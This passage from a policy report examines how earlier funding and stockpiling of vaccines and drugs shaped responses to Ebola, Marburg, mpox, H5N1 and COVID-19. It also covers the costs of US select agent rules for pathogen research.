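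Earlier spending on vaccine platforms saved time in the laboratory. Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine uses the same carrier virus as its COVID-19 vaccine. According to Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026), the researchers went from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks. CEPI's funding for the Oxford program and its manufacturing partner was $8.6 million, a small sum for vaccine development.

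BARDA had awarded its large filovirus vaccine contracts for viruses other than Bundibugyo. In 2021 the agency offered IAVI, a non-profit developer, up to $126 million to develop vaccines against Sudan and Marburg viruses (IAVI, 2021). A later contract offered the Sabin Vaccine Institute, another non-profit, up to $214 million for the same purpose. The choice was defensible because both viruses had caused more outbreaks than Bundibugyo, and Marburg is often deadlier. But it left Bundibugyo, which caused the next epidemic, as the only dangerous Ebola virus for which nobody had tested a vaccine in people.

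### Trial results so far

By the start of December, none of the Bundibugyo trials had reported whether its products work. According to *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks*, a Reuters report carried by Channel Africa, more than 1,000 patients had joined the treatment trial and 21 percent of them had died, compared with about half of all patients in the outbreak. An independent board was due to review the data before Christmas.

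The 21 percent figure is not evidence that the drugs work. Trial patients had to reach a treatment centre alive and agree to take part, whereas the figure for the whole outbreak includes people who died at home. Trial centres may also provide better fluids, monitoring and nursing. Because the 21 percent combines patients in every treatment group, it doesn't show how many lives, if any, the drugs saved. Only a comparison between the groups can separate the drugs' effect from that of good care.

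A second trial, EBO-PEP, is testing whether the antiviral pill obeldesivir can prevent illness after contact with a patient. Participants must have had contact within the previous five days and have no symptoms, and half receive a placebo, according to ABC News' *Inside the study for a remedy to fight Congo's deadliest Ebola outbreak* (2026). Staff check participants daily for 21 days. More than 800 people had enrolled by the end of November. A pill could protect contacts until a vaccine takes effect, if teams can find them soon enough.

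The Tumaini vaccine trial uses ring vaccination, as the Guinea trial did, and can test several vaccines under one protocol, so each developer doesn't have to set up a separate trial in a war zone. Results are due in 2027.

### How much of the difference the products explain

Congo had 64 cases in an outbreak with a licensed vaccine and more than 12,000 in an outbreak without one. The outbreaks also differed in many other ways, so the vaccine may not account for the whole gap.

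Uganda's outbreak shows that a country with an experienced response system and few introductions of the Bundibugyo virus could contain it without a countermeasure. The same epidemic crossed the border into Uganda, which also had no specific vaccine or approved treatment. Uganda declared its outbreak over on 28 July after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths (Langtree, 2026, *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*). Some of those patients had caught the virus in Uganda, so health workers there stopped local transmission.

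Detection also differed between the two outbreaks. More than 500 cases were confirmed in Ituri within three weeks of the declaration, which suggests that the virus had spread widely there before officials recognised it. A vaccine campaign that began on the tenth day would have faced a much larger outbreak than the one in Kasai. Armed conflict also makes work harder in the north-east. WHO reports that insecurity, displacement, poor transport and fear have hampered the response, and that teams have followed up 79 to 84 percent of listed contacts each week, below the target of 95 percent.

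The epidemic of 2018–20 is a better comparison than Kasai because it struck the same region. Armed groups attacked health workers then as well, and many residents distrusted the response. Zaire virus caused that epidemic. Vaccination with Ervebo began a week after the declaration, and more than 300,000 people received the vaccine. Congo recorded 3,317 confirmed cases in almost two years, about a quarter of the number in the first seven months of the Bundibugyo epidemic.

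This comparison suggests that a vaccine matters but does not show how much. The viruses differ, and foreign aid had shrunk by 2026. The US Agency for International Development, a major donor to the earlier response, closed in 2025. Even with Ervebo, the 2018–20 epidemic became the second largest on record at the time. A vaccine evidently helps in a conflict zone, but it does not make up for being unable to reach people.

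Vaccinating even some contacts could change the course of the current epidemic. From the end of July to the start of December, Congo confirmed an average of about 500 new cases a week, with no sustained rise or fall. If testing has kept pace, each patient is infecting about one other person. If half of the people who would otherwise fall ill are on a contact list, teams vaccinate 80 percent of those, and the vaccine is 84 percent effective, as Meakin and colleagues estimated for Ervebo against Zaire virus, vaccination would prevent 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.84, or about a third, of new infections. Each patient would then infect about 0.66 others, and weekly cases would fall by about a third with each generation of infections, or about every two weeks.

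The real effect would be smaller, since some contacts would become infected before the vaccine had time to work, and the assumption about contact lists is optimistic for Ituri. Still, on those assumptions, an effective vaccine could have started to shrink the epidemic without reaching everyone, which is why the delay between July and November was harmful.

### Sudan and Marburg viruses: vaccines waiting for a trial

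Two Sudan virus outbreaks have tested the value of a partly developed vaccine. Uganda declared the first of them on 20 September 2022, and it caused 164 confirmed and probable cases. Several vaccines had already gone through laboratory studies or early human trials, but none was in vials and ready for a trial in Uganda. Sabin's was the first to arrive, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, but it came on 8 December, after the last patient had left hospital. That was too late to begin the trial among patients' contacts.

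Uganda was ready when Sudan virus returned. It declared an outbreak on 30 January 2025 and started a ring-vaccination trial four days later, using doses of IAVI's vaccine that were already in the country. BARDA had funded that vaccine under the 2021 contract, and Ugandan researchers had prepared the trial protocol after the earlier outbreak. Health workers also had supplies of MBP134 and remdesivir. The outbreak ended in April with 14 cases and four deaths.

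Rwanda moved almost as quickly against Marburg virus. It declared its first outbreak on 27 September 2024 and began vaccinating health workers with Sabin's unlicensed vaccine on 6 October. About 1,700 people received it. Doctors gave patients remdesivir and an experimental antibody, MBP091, and put some of the sickest on ventilators. Fifteen of the 66 patients died (23 percent), compared with about half in earlier Marburg outbreaks.

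| Outbreak | Vaccine status when the outbreak began | Days to first vaccination | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaire, Congo, 2018–20 | Effective in a trial, unlicensed | 7 | 3,470 | 2,287 |
| Sudan, Uganda, 2022 | Early testing, no doses ready | Doses arrived on day 79 | 164 | 77 |
| Marburg, Rwanda, 2024 | Early human trials, doses ready | 9 | 66 | 15 |
| Sudan, Uganda, 2025 | Early human trials, doses in the country | 4 | 14 | 4 |
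| Zaire, Congo, 2025 | Licensed and stockpiled | 10 | 64 | 45 |
| Bundibugyo, Congo, 2026 | No specific vaccine tested in people | 199 for a specific vaccine | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The counts include probable cases, except for the Bundibugyo epidemic, where they cover confirmed cases up to 2 December.

Unlicensed vaccines reached people as fast as the licensed one when early safety trials were complete and doses were already in vials. Governments may therefore be able to get most of the speed without paying for the last and most expensive stages of development. BARDA's first payment to Sabin under the later contract was about $35 million, for up to 100,000 doses of the Sudan vaccine. That is less than CEPI committed to Bundibugyo vaccines in the first three weeks of the 2026 emergency.

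However, these outbreaks show only that the responses were fast. The 2025 outbreak in Uganda had too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked. Rwanda vaccinated health workers without a comparison group, and its low death rate could reflect good hospital care, early treatment or the fact that most patients were working-age health workers. Both countries also had strong response systems, which probably explain the fast trials and the small outbreaks.

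Ethiopia fared worse than Rwanda. It declared its first Marburg outbreak, in the south of the country, on 14 November 2025 and declared it over in January 2026. Nine of the 14 patients with confirmed infections died, though the same kinds of experimental treatment existed. Sabin again sent vaccine. With so few patients, a few who arrived late could account for much of the gap between the two countries' death rates, so neither rate is a fair measure of the drugs.

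### Mpox in 2022

The United States had a licensed vaccine, MVA-BN, when the 2022 mpox outbreak began, and had received more than 20 million doses over the previous decade. But when doctors in Massachusetts identified the first American case on 18 May, the stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses, enough for 1,200 people, as Goldstein and Otterman reported in *The New York Times* that August. The rest had expired, and officials had put off replacing them while they waited for a freeze-dried version that would last longer.

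The government owned much more vaccine in Denmark. About 370,000 doses were in vials and ready to ship. Another 786,000 were in vials, but the FDA would not release them until late July because it had not inspected the new plant that filled them. Most of the supply was frozen bulk vaccine, enough for more than ten million doses, which a factory still had to thaw and put into vials. By the time HHS ordered that work, the manufacturer had promised some of its production slots to other customers.

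The FDA inspection was the most avoidable delay, since it required no new science or money. The plant had been ready for inspection before the outbreak, but no one had treated an inspection as urgent for a vaccine against an eradicated disease.

HHS also sent the vaccine through the stockpile's delivery system instead of the one used for routine vaccines. The stockpile's system served only a few sites in each state, so health departments had to move doses onwards themselves. On 9 August, to stretch the supply, the FDA authorised injecting one-fifth of the usual dose into the skin instead of under it. Officials could justify this because an NIH-sponsored trial (Frey et al., 2015) had found a similar immune response with the smaller dose.

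American mpox cases peaked in early August 2022, at more than 400 a day. HHS had shipped fewer than 400,000 doses of vaccine by the end of July, and people needed two doses four weeks apart, so few were fully vaccinated at the peak. Behaviour changed sooner, and in a survey by Delaney and colleagues (2022), 48 percent of men who have sex with men said they had reduced their number of partners because of the outbreak. Vaccination probably helped keep cases low afterwards, but it cannot explain most of the initial fall.

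The government had more than 100 million doses of ACAM2000, an older, riskier smallpox vaccine. Health departments hardly used it, because many of the people at highest risk of mpox had HIV, which makes the vaccine more dangerous. This was a reasonable decision in an outbreak that killed few people, but officials might have decided differently in a smallpox attack.

Tecovirimat was in much better supply than MVA-BN, but the FDA had approved it only for smallpox. Doctors therefore had to enrol each mpox patient in a special-access program, which at first required hours of paperwork. The resulting delays probably did little harm, because later trials found no clear benefit in most patients. But nobody knew that at the time, and the same obstacle would have done more harm if the drug had been effective.

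The countries where mpox had been spreading for decades waited much longer for the vaccine. Congo received its first large delivery in September 2024 and began vaccinating people the next month, more than two years after clinics in New York did. The affected African countries had no purchase contracts like the American one.

### The H5N1 vaccine stockpile

The United States has also been building a reserve of vaccine against H5N1 bird flu since 2005. Much of it is bulk antigen, which companies store separately from the adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response. Bulk storage costs less than replacing finished doses, and officials can add new antigen as the virus changes. But as the mpox outbreak showed, bulk vaccine still has to be put into vials before it can be used.

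H5N1 appeared in American dairy cattle in March 2024. HHS ordered manufacturers to finish about 4.8 million vaccine doses that spring, and in October it awarded $72 million to bring the total to ten million by early 2025. At two doses each, that would cover five million people, about 1.5 percent of the population. The reserve is meant to protect health workers and other essential workers until factories can produce a vaccine matched to the pandemic strain.

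Stockpiled H5N1 vaccine seems to keep well. Oshansky and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers vaccine stored for up to 12 years, along with an adjuvant, and found that it still produced an immune response. Khurana and colleagues (2024) tested blood from people vaccinated against older H5N1 strains and found antibodies that neutralised the branch of the virus now spreading in animals. These results are encouraging, but both studies measured antibodies, and no one has shown that the stockpiled vaccine prevents illness in people exposed to the current virus.

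Finland began offering an H5N1 vaccine to poultry and fur-farm workers and others at risk in the summer of 2024. American officials chose not to vaccinate farm workers, although most of the roughly 70 Americans who caught the virus in 2024 and 2025 worked with infected animals. Nearly all had mild illness, and the virus was not spreading between people, so a vaccination campaign would have brought little benefit. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and roughly one in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, as a result. Holding back the H5N1 doses was defensible, but it means the United States has so far tested only filling vials from its reserve, not delivering doses to millions of workers in the first weeks of a pandemic.

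## Vaccine platforms and the funding history of the COVID-19 vaccines

No government had stockpiled anything against SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because nobody knew about it before the end of 2019. Yet by December 2020 the FDA had authorized two vaccines for emergency use. Until then, vaccines had taken an average of 10.7 years to go from laboratory studies to approval, and about 94 percent of candidates had failed, according to figures cited in *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues, 2021).

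Governments paid for much of the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines before 2020, and they spent far more once the pandemic began. Only the earlier spending is evidence about the value of funding countermeasures before a threat appears.

### A spike protein that holds its shape

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a surface protein called the spike. The spike has a compact "prefusion" shape, which unfolds when the virus fuses with a cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the prefusion shape. Spikes made in a laboratory tend to unfold on their own, so a vaccine that uses the natural protein may train the immune system partly on the wrong shape.

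Researchers discovered the importance of this shape while studying respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces the work to a failed RSV vaccine from 1966. In 2013 a group that included Barney Graham of NIH identified the prefusion form of RSV's equivalent protein, which turned out to be a much better vaccine target. In 2016 Graham and his collaborators determined the prefusion structure of the spike from a coronavirus that causes colds.

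The group then turned to MERS, a much deadlier coronavirus first identified in 2012. In 2017 they reported that two small changes to the MERS spike held it in its prefusion shape. In 2020 the same changes worked in the SARS-CoV-2 spike, and Moderna, Pfizer-BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used them in their vaccines.

Kiszewski and colleagues found that NIH funding for published research on coronavirus vaccines rose after outbreaks over this period and then quickly fell. It dropped sharply after 2015, even though WHO named coronaviruses as a pandemic threat in 2016.

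### mRNA and viral vectors

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making one viral protein. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Early versions caused inflammation, and the mRNA broke down easily. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found a way to modify mRNA so that it caused much less inflammation. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in British Columbia developed the tiny fat particles that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells, with substantial funding from the Canadian government.

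The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the American military, began investing in vaccines made from genetic material in 2011 to protect troops from infectious diseases. It funded Moderna and the German company CureVac, which began a human trial of an mRNA rabies vaccine in 2013. In 2016 BARDA gave Moderna an award for a vaccine against Zika, a mosquito-borne virus then spreading through the Americas. Neither vaccine reached the market, but the Zika award helped pay for clinical trials and manufacturing capacity.

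Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Two such vaccines against MERS went through early human trials before 2020. One came from the University of Oxford, which used the same carrier virus for the COVID-19 vaccine it developed with AstraZeneca. Cross and colleagues (2021) estimated that public and charitable funders provided at least 97 percent of the identifiable research funding for the Oxford platform.

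Developers of both kinds of vaccine could move quickly because they already had standard production methods. Kiszewski and colleagues explain that manufacturers of older kinds of vaccine, by contrast, had to work out how to grow and purify a new virus or protein.

### Moderna's vaccine, from sequence to authorization

| Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
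| 13 January | 3 | NIH and Moderna settle on the vaccine's design |
| 7 February | 28 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials |
| 16 March | 66 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 16 April | 97 | BARDA makes its first pandemic award to Moderna, up to $483 million |
| 15 May | 126 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | 199 | The efficacy trial begins |
| 16 November | 311 | Moderna announces the first efficacy result |
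| 18 December | 343 | The FDA issues an emergency use authorization |

NIH and Moderna could choose a COVID-19 vaccine design in three days because they had already been working together on MERS. CEPI paid to manufacture the first batch. The vaccine was therefore in human trials a month before BARDA's first pandemic award.

Testing and building up production took most of the other 277 days. About 30,000 people joined the efficacy trial. In the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had developed COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 94 percent. Efficacy could be measured quickly partly because so many Americans were catching the virus, which earlier spending could not have guaranteed.

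### Tracing the money

Lalani and colleagues worked backwards from the finished mRNA vaccines, identifying 121 relevant patents. They compiled a list of 205 researchers from the patents and from histories of the field, and searched for those researchers' papers and the NIH grants that supported the papers. They judged 34 of 2,676 grants to be directly related to the vaccines. They added contracts from BARDA and the Department of Defense and converted all amounts to 2022 dollars.

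| Funder | Research and development before 2020 | Research and development, 2020 to March 2022 | Vaccine purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $116 million | $540 million | none |
| BARDA | $148 million | $1,825 million | $21,842 million |
| Department of Defense | $72 million | none listed | $7,368 million |
| Total | $337 million | $2,366 million | $29,210 million |

The $337 million spent over 35 years before the pandemic made up only 1 percent of the $31.9 billion total, but about an eighth of the research and development spending. It was also small by biodefense standards. At about $250 million a year, the stockpile would have spent that much on anthrax vaccine in 16 months.

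Very little of this money went towards preparing for a coronavirus pandemic. BARDA's entire pre-pandemic contribution was the Zika award, a response to an earlier epidemic. NIH had supported the RSV work because RSV puts children in hospital every winter. DARPA is the clearest case of an agency funding a platform because it expected unfamiliar diseases. Project BioShield does not appear in the accounts. The history is better evidence for funding basic science and flexible technology than for stockpiling.

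Kiszewski and colleagues reached a much larger total by starting with technologies instead of inventors. They searched for published research on ten vaccine technologies used in COVID-19 candidates and found 51,530 papers, of which 8,420 acknowledged NIH support. The associated grants totaled $17.2 billion between 2000 and 2019. Lalani and colleagues attribute $943 million of that total to mRNA, about eight times their own figure for NIH.

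The two totals measure different things. Suppose a laboratory with a $2 million annual grant publishes one paper on mRNA vaccines and nine on other subjects. Kiszewski's method can count the full $2 million for that year. Lalani's method counts the grant only if its lead researcher is a listed inventor and its description mentions one of the critical inventions. Kiszewski's total therefore includes a lot of loosely related work, while Lalani's omits grants to researchers who helped the field but hold no patents. Lalani and colleagues set aside another 603 grants, worth $5.9 billion, as indirectly related, and they call their $337 million a substantial underestimate. Neither total includes private investment or the money from Canada and Germany.

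The narrow total is misleadingly low for a government deciding what to fund next, because Lalani and colleagues identified the important grants already knowing which vaccines had worked. Without that knowledge, officials in 2005 had to support many approaches to get one success. NIH spending is a poor predictor of success. NIH has spent billions of dollars on HIV vaccines without producing a licensed one, yet it gave little money to the published research behind the Ebola and dengue vaccines before their approval.

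### What Operation Warp Speed added

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, supported six main candidates. Two used mRNA, two used viral vectors and two used purified proteins, so that a problem with one technology would not stop them all. Companies normally wait for trial results before making a product in bulk, because the doses will be worthless if the trials fail. Warp Speed paid companies to start production while the trials were still running.

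Moderna had never brought a product to market and relied heavily on this support. BARDA paid about $1.8 billion for Moderna's clinical trials and placed large advance orders. Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development. It accepted a $1.95 billion advance order for 100 million doses, payable on successful delivery, and the FDA authorized its vaccine a week before Moderna's. In the first orders, the government paid $19.50 per dose for Pfizer's vaccine and $15.25 for Moderna's.

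The difference fits the experience with BioShield contracts, which left small companies short of money during development. Pfizer was not fully independent of government, however, because its partner BioNTech received $445 million from Germany and their vaccine used licensed technology that American public research had helped produce.

The American government obtained few lasting rights in return for its money. Lalani and colleagues cite estimates that an mRNA dose costs $1 to $3 to make. By 2022 the government was paying Moderna $26.36 a dose, and Pfizer was planning to charge insurers $110 to $130 once public purchases ended. Morten (2023) argues in *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* that a private company captured value the public had created, and recommends better contracts. Better terms would be easier to negotiate before an emergency, when a company needs support and other governments are not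 competing for the same doses.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

The most widely cited estimate of the deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to death records from 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths by 8 December 2021. Because many countries missed large numbers of deaths, they also fitted the model to excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

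The simulation without vaccines assumes that people and governments would have behaved exactly as they did. More deaths would probably have led to more restrictions and caution. In that case, the vaccines saved fewer lives than the model estimates but spared people more months of isolation. The 95 percent interval around the higher estimate, 19.1 to 20.4 million, does not include this uncertainty.

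Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, obtained a much lower figure of 2.5 million deaths over nearly four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. The version published in *JAMA Health Forum* in July 2025 has the same estimate, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. They divided the population into groups by age and living situation, and calculated the deaths prevented in each group as

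*L* = *N* × *P* × *F* × *E*

where *N* is the number of people vaccinated, *P* the share who would have caught the virus without a vaccine, *F* the share of infections that would have been fatal, and *E* the vaccine's effectiveness against death. They attributed 57 percent of the benefit to the period after the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million deaths prevented before then, less than a tenth of Watson's lower estimate for almost the same period.

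Small disagreements about each term can produce large differences in the estimate of lives saved because the formula multiplies the terms. If 20 percent of one million vaccinated older people would have caught the virus, 2 percent of infections would have been fatal and the vaccine is 75 percent effective, vaccination saves 3,000 lives. With 50 percent infected, 5 percent fatality and 90 percent effectiveness, it saves 22,500. These numbers are illustrative, but Ioannidis and colleagues did assume 20 percent infection and 75 percent effectiveness for the period before Omicron.

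They also counted only deaths prevented among vaccinated people, whereas Watson's model includes unvaccinated people who avoided infection because others were vaccinated. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that counting only the direct effect gives a lower bound if vaccination also protects other people. But this explains little of the gap, because Watson and colleagues attributed 15.5 million of their 19.8 million deaths averted to direct protection, which is still 14 times the lower estimate.

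Estimates of deaths averted depend most on the fatality rates used. Owusu-Boaitey, Böttcher and colleagues (2026) report in *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden* that the choice of rates can change the result about tenfold. They consider the lower rates less plausible, because these came partly from antibody surveys of unrepresentative groups and partly from countries that under-reported deaths. For example, one of the low estimates for children cannot be correct, because COVID-19 deaths as a share of all children in the United States and Mexico exceeded the estimated fatality rate among infected children at a time when most children had not yet been infected.

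Children account for hardly any of the deaths prevented, so this error has little direct effect on the total, but it is a reason to doubt the surveys behind the low rates. Both sides have also relied on or defended fatality estimates that their own members helped to produce.

CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a third estimate, which falls between the other two and comes from a study of deaths from all causes in 141 countries. Watson's figure is probably too high because it is based on an assumption of unchanged behaviour, and Ioannidis's is probably too low because of the fatality rates used. It seems reasonable to conclude that vaccination prevented several million deaths in the first year, though the evidence does not support a precise number.

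The programs were worth their cost on any of these estimates. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimated that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide. Using Watson's higher estimate of deaths averted, they valued the benefits at $4.8 trillion to $64.3 trillion, depending on the method. If the benefits were only an eighteenth as large, in line with Ioannidis's figure for the period before Omicron, the lowest valuation would still be about $265 billion, more than three times the cost. Benjamin and colleagues excluded spending on research before 2020 because that money had already been spent, so their result does not measure the return on preparation.

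### How much later the vaccines would have come

Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how long the vaccines would have taken without the earlier research. The 10.7-year average is a poor guide because it describes companies working without emergency funding or a major epidemic under way, so comparisons between vaccines are more useful.

Several vaccines that used less of the new technology arrived at nearly the same time. Britain authorised the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which used a spike without the two stabilising changes, on 30 December 2020. China approved Sinopharm's vaccine, made by the much older method of growing and inactivating the whole virus, around the same date. Four of the first ten candidates to enter human trials were inactivated vaccines. The world would probably still have had some vaccine by early 2021 without mRNA or the stabilised spike.

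It would probably have had fewer doses of highly effective vaccine. Sinopharm's vaccine was about 78 percent effective against symptomatic disease in its main trial, and Sinovac's, another Chinese inactivated vaccine, was about 51 percent effective in Brazil. The mRNA vaccines were 94 to 95 percent effective. These trials took place in different countries and counted cases differently, so the differences in effectiveness are approximate.

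CureVac's failure suggests that the details of the platform mattered. Its COVID-19 vaccine used mRNA and the stabilised spike but not the chemical modification from Karikó and Weissman's work, and it was only 48 percent effective. CureVac had to use a much lower dose than Moderna because higher doses caused too many side effects. Newer variants were also circulating during its trial, which explains part of its lower effectiveness.

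In *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, Okuyama (2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that developed an mRNA vaccine more slowly. He credits the faster firms' success to government support and years of research and clinical experience with other diseases. Japan did not approve its first domestically developed mRNA vaccine, from Daiichi Sankyo, until August 2023, more than two and a half years after the Moderna and BioNTech vaccines were first authorized. But this delay overstates the value of a head start, because a company that was already behind had less reason to hurry once other vaccines were available.

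The comparisons suggest that earlier research brought highly effective vaccines forward by months, and perhaps by a year or more. Even a one-month gain would have justified the expense. If a month's delay would have meant losing one-twelfth of the lives saved in the first year, that gain would have saved about 90,000 lives on Ioannidis's low estimate. The $337 million of directly related funding would then work out to about $3,700 per life saved. Including all $17.2 billion of NIH spending on ten technologies raises the cost to about $190,000, still far below the $10.5 million that Benjamin and colleagues use as the value of preventing one American death.

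### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI and the G7 governments set a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The plan depends on developing and testing prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses in advance, and on keeping factories and clinical trial networks ready.

Moderna's timeline shows how ambitious a 100-day vaccine is. The company took 66 days to get from the virus's genetic sequence to the first volunteer. Participants in its efficacy trial received two doses 28 days apart, and investigators counted cases only from 14 days after the second dose. Even if that trial had begun on day 66, no case could have counted until day 108. Meeting the 100-day goal would therefore require faster manufacturing, a single dose, or authorization before the trial has measured protection against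 disease. Regulators might rely on antibody levels if earlier research on a related virus had shown which levels protect people.

Many specialists doubt that the mission can succeed. *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation*, an April 2026 editorial, describes a survey of 85 experts by Pencelli and colleagues. Among those from high-income countries, 57.9 percent expected the mission to fail, while those from poorer countries were somewhat more optimistic. Two-thirds of all respondents named unstable funding as the greatest obstacle. The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak supports these doubts, since a vaccine designed against that virus took 199 days to reach its first efficacy-trial participant.

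### The cancelled mRNA projects

The United States cut its support for mRNA vaccines in 2025. In January, shortly before the administration changed, HHS had awarded Moderna about $590 million to develop pandemic influenza vaccines, on top of $176 million in 2024. The new administration cancelled the award in May and gave up its right to buy the H5 bird flu vaccine in advance. That day, Moderna reported that nearly all of about 300 volunteers in an early trial had developed antibody levels associated with protection.

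In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The 22 included existing contracts and proposals that BARDA had not yet funded, and HHS allowed some late-stage work to finish. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections and that a single mutation could make them ineffective. HHS had earlier called the technology under-tested.

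Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, called the decision a dangerous reversal that put millions of lives at risk. Kennedy was right that protection against COVID-19 infection faded within months and that new variants partly escaped it. But protection against severe illness lasted longer, and it accounts for most of the lives saved. Even Ioannidis and colleagues, who assumed that the vaccines were only 50 percent effective against death during the Omicron period, credited them with saving about 1.4 million lives in that period. The technology was also not under-tested by 2025, since billions of doses had been given.

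HHS instead invested in Generation Gold Standard, a $500 million program announced in May 2025 to develop vaccines from inactivated whole viruses, starting with influenza and coronaviruses. Because a whole virus exposes the immune system to several proteins rather than one, such a vaccine might protect against a wider range of strains. The idea is reasonable to test, but manufacturers still have to grow each new virus, so the approach loses much of the speed that made mRNA useful in 2020. HHS expected its universal influenza vaccine to reach FDA review by 2029, so the program could not quickly replace the cancelled projects. NIH scientists had developed the platform, and critics questioned why HHS had put so much money into one approach without an open competition.

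A government that wants speed and breadth would fund the two technologies side by side, as Warp Speed did. The 22 cancelled projects shared some risks because they all used mRNA, but they involved different developers and targets. Replacing them with a single program leaves the government more exposed if its chosen approach fails.

The mRNA platform has survived commercially. In 2026 the FDA at first refused to review Moderna's seasonal influenza vaccine, and its staff later criticised parts of the evidence (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). Its advisers then backed the vaccine unanimously, and the FDA had approved it by mid-August. Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warned that public scepticism about mRNA could still limit the vaccine's use. The approval is in tension with Kennedy's claim, since the FDA is part of his department.

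Sales of a seasonal vaccine can keep mRNA factories and staff working between pandemics, whereas BARDA's manufacturing centres sat idle. But these sales do not create a market for a bird flu vaccine that few people need yet. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to provide up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's H5 vaccine, less than a tenth of the award that HHS had cancelled.

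## What restrictions on dual-use research have achieved and cost

The US government paid for vaccines and drugs while tightening control over the pathogens and experiments that scientists needed to develop them. Its rules govern who may possess a dangerous pathogen and which experiments may receive public money. Officials have also been trying to make companies check orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers can roughly estimate what such rules cost, but the benefits are much harder to observe.

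### The select agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. No law prohibited him from having them. The supplier became suspicious and alerted the CDC, and police found the vials unopened in his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud for lying about having a laboratory. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes how the case led Congress to order the first list of select agents in 1996. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the system, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge.

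At first, the rules covered only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent. When the FBI investigated the anthrax letters in 2001, it asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, and the CDC's list was probably incomplete. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then barred certain people from possessing listed agents, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required every laboratory holding a listed agent to register, submit to inspections and send the government the names and fingerprints of everyone who needed access. By the end of 2012 the program covered more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 people. Thirteen of the most dangerous agents, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, now require extra physical barriers, alarms and continuing checks on staff.

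The rules let prosecutors act before an attack, because an unregistered buyer like Harris would now be committing a crime just by having the bacteria. Between 2004 and 2010, a period with 3,412 transfers, laboratories reported 88 possible losses and no thefts. Investigators confirmed one loss, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that sample. However, nobody collected comparable reports before the rules, so these figures cannot show that thefts fell.

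The FBI blamed an Army scientist for the anthrax letters, and someone with a legitimate job and no criminal record would probably have passed the new checks. The continuing assessments of staff are meant to address this weakness. Casadevall and Relman, two microbiologists whose 2010 critique Morse discusses, also pointed out that many select agents occur in nature, so a person with some training might not need a laboratory's stock. They thought the rules helped most with agents that no longer circulate, such as the smallpox virus.

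### What the rules did to anthrax and Ebola research

Dias and colleagues published the main study of the rules' drawbacks in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws, excluding papers that the rules would not have affected, such as reviews. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They counted papers and authors, traced which institutions published together, and compared the number of papers with American research funding.

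The number of papers on the two regulated pathogens rose after 2002 because funding had risen a great deal, but the number of papers per dollar fell.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *K. pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

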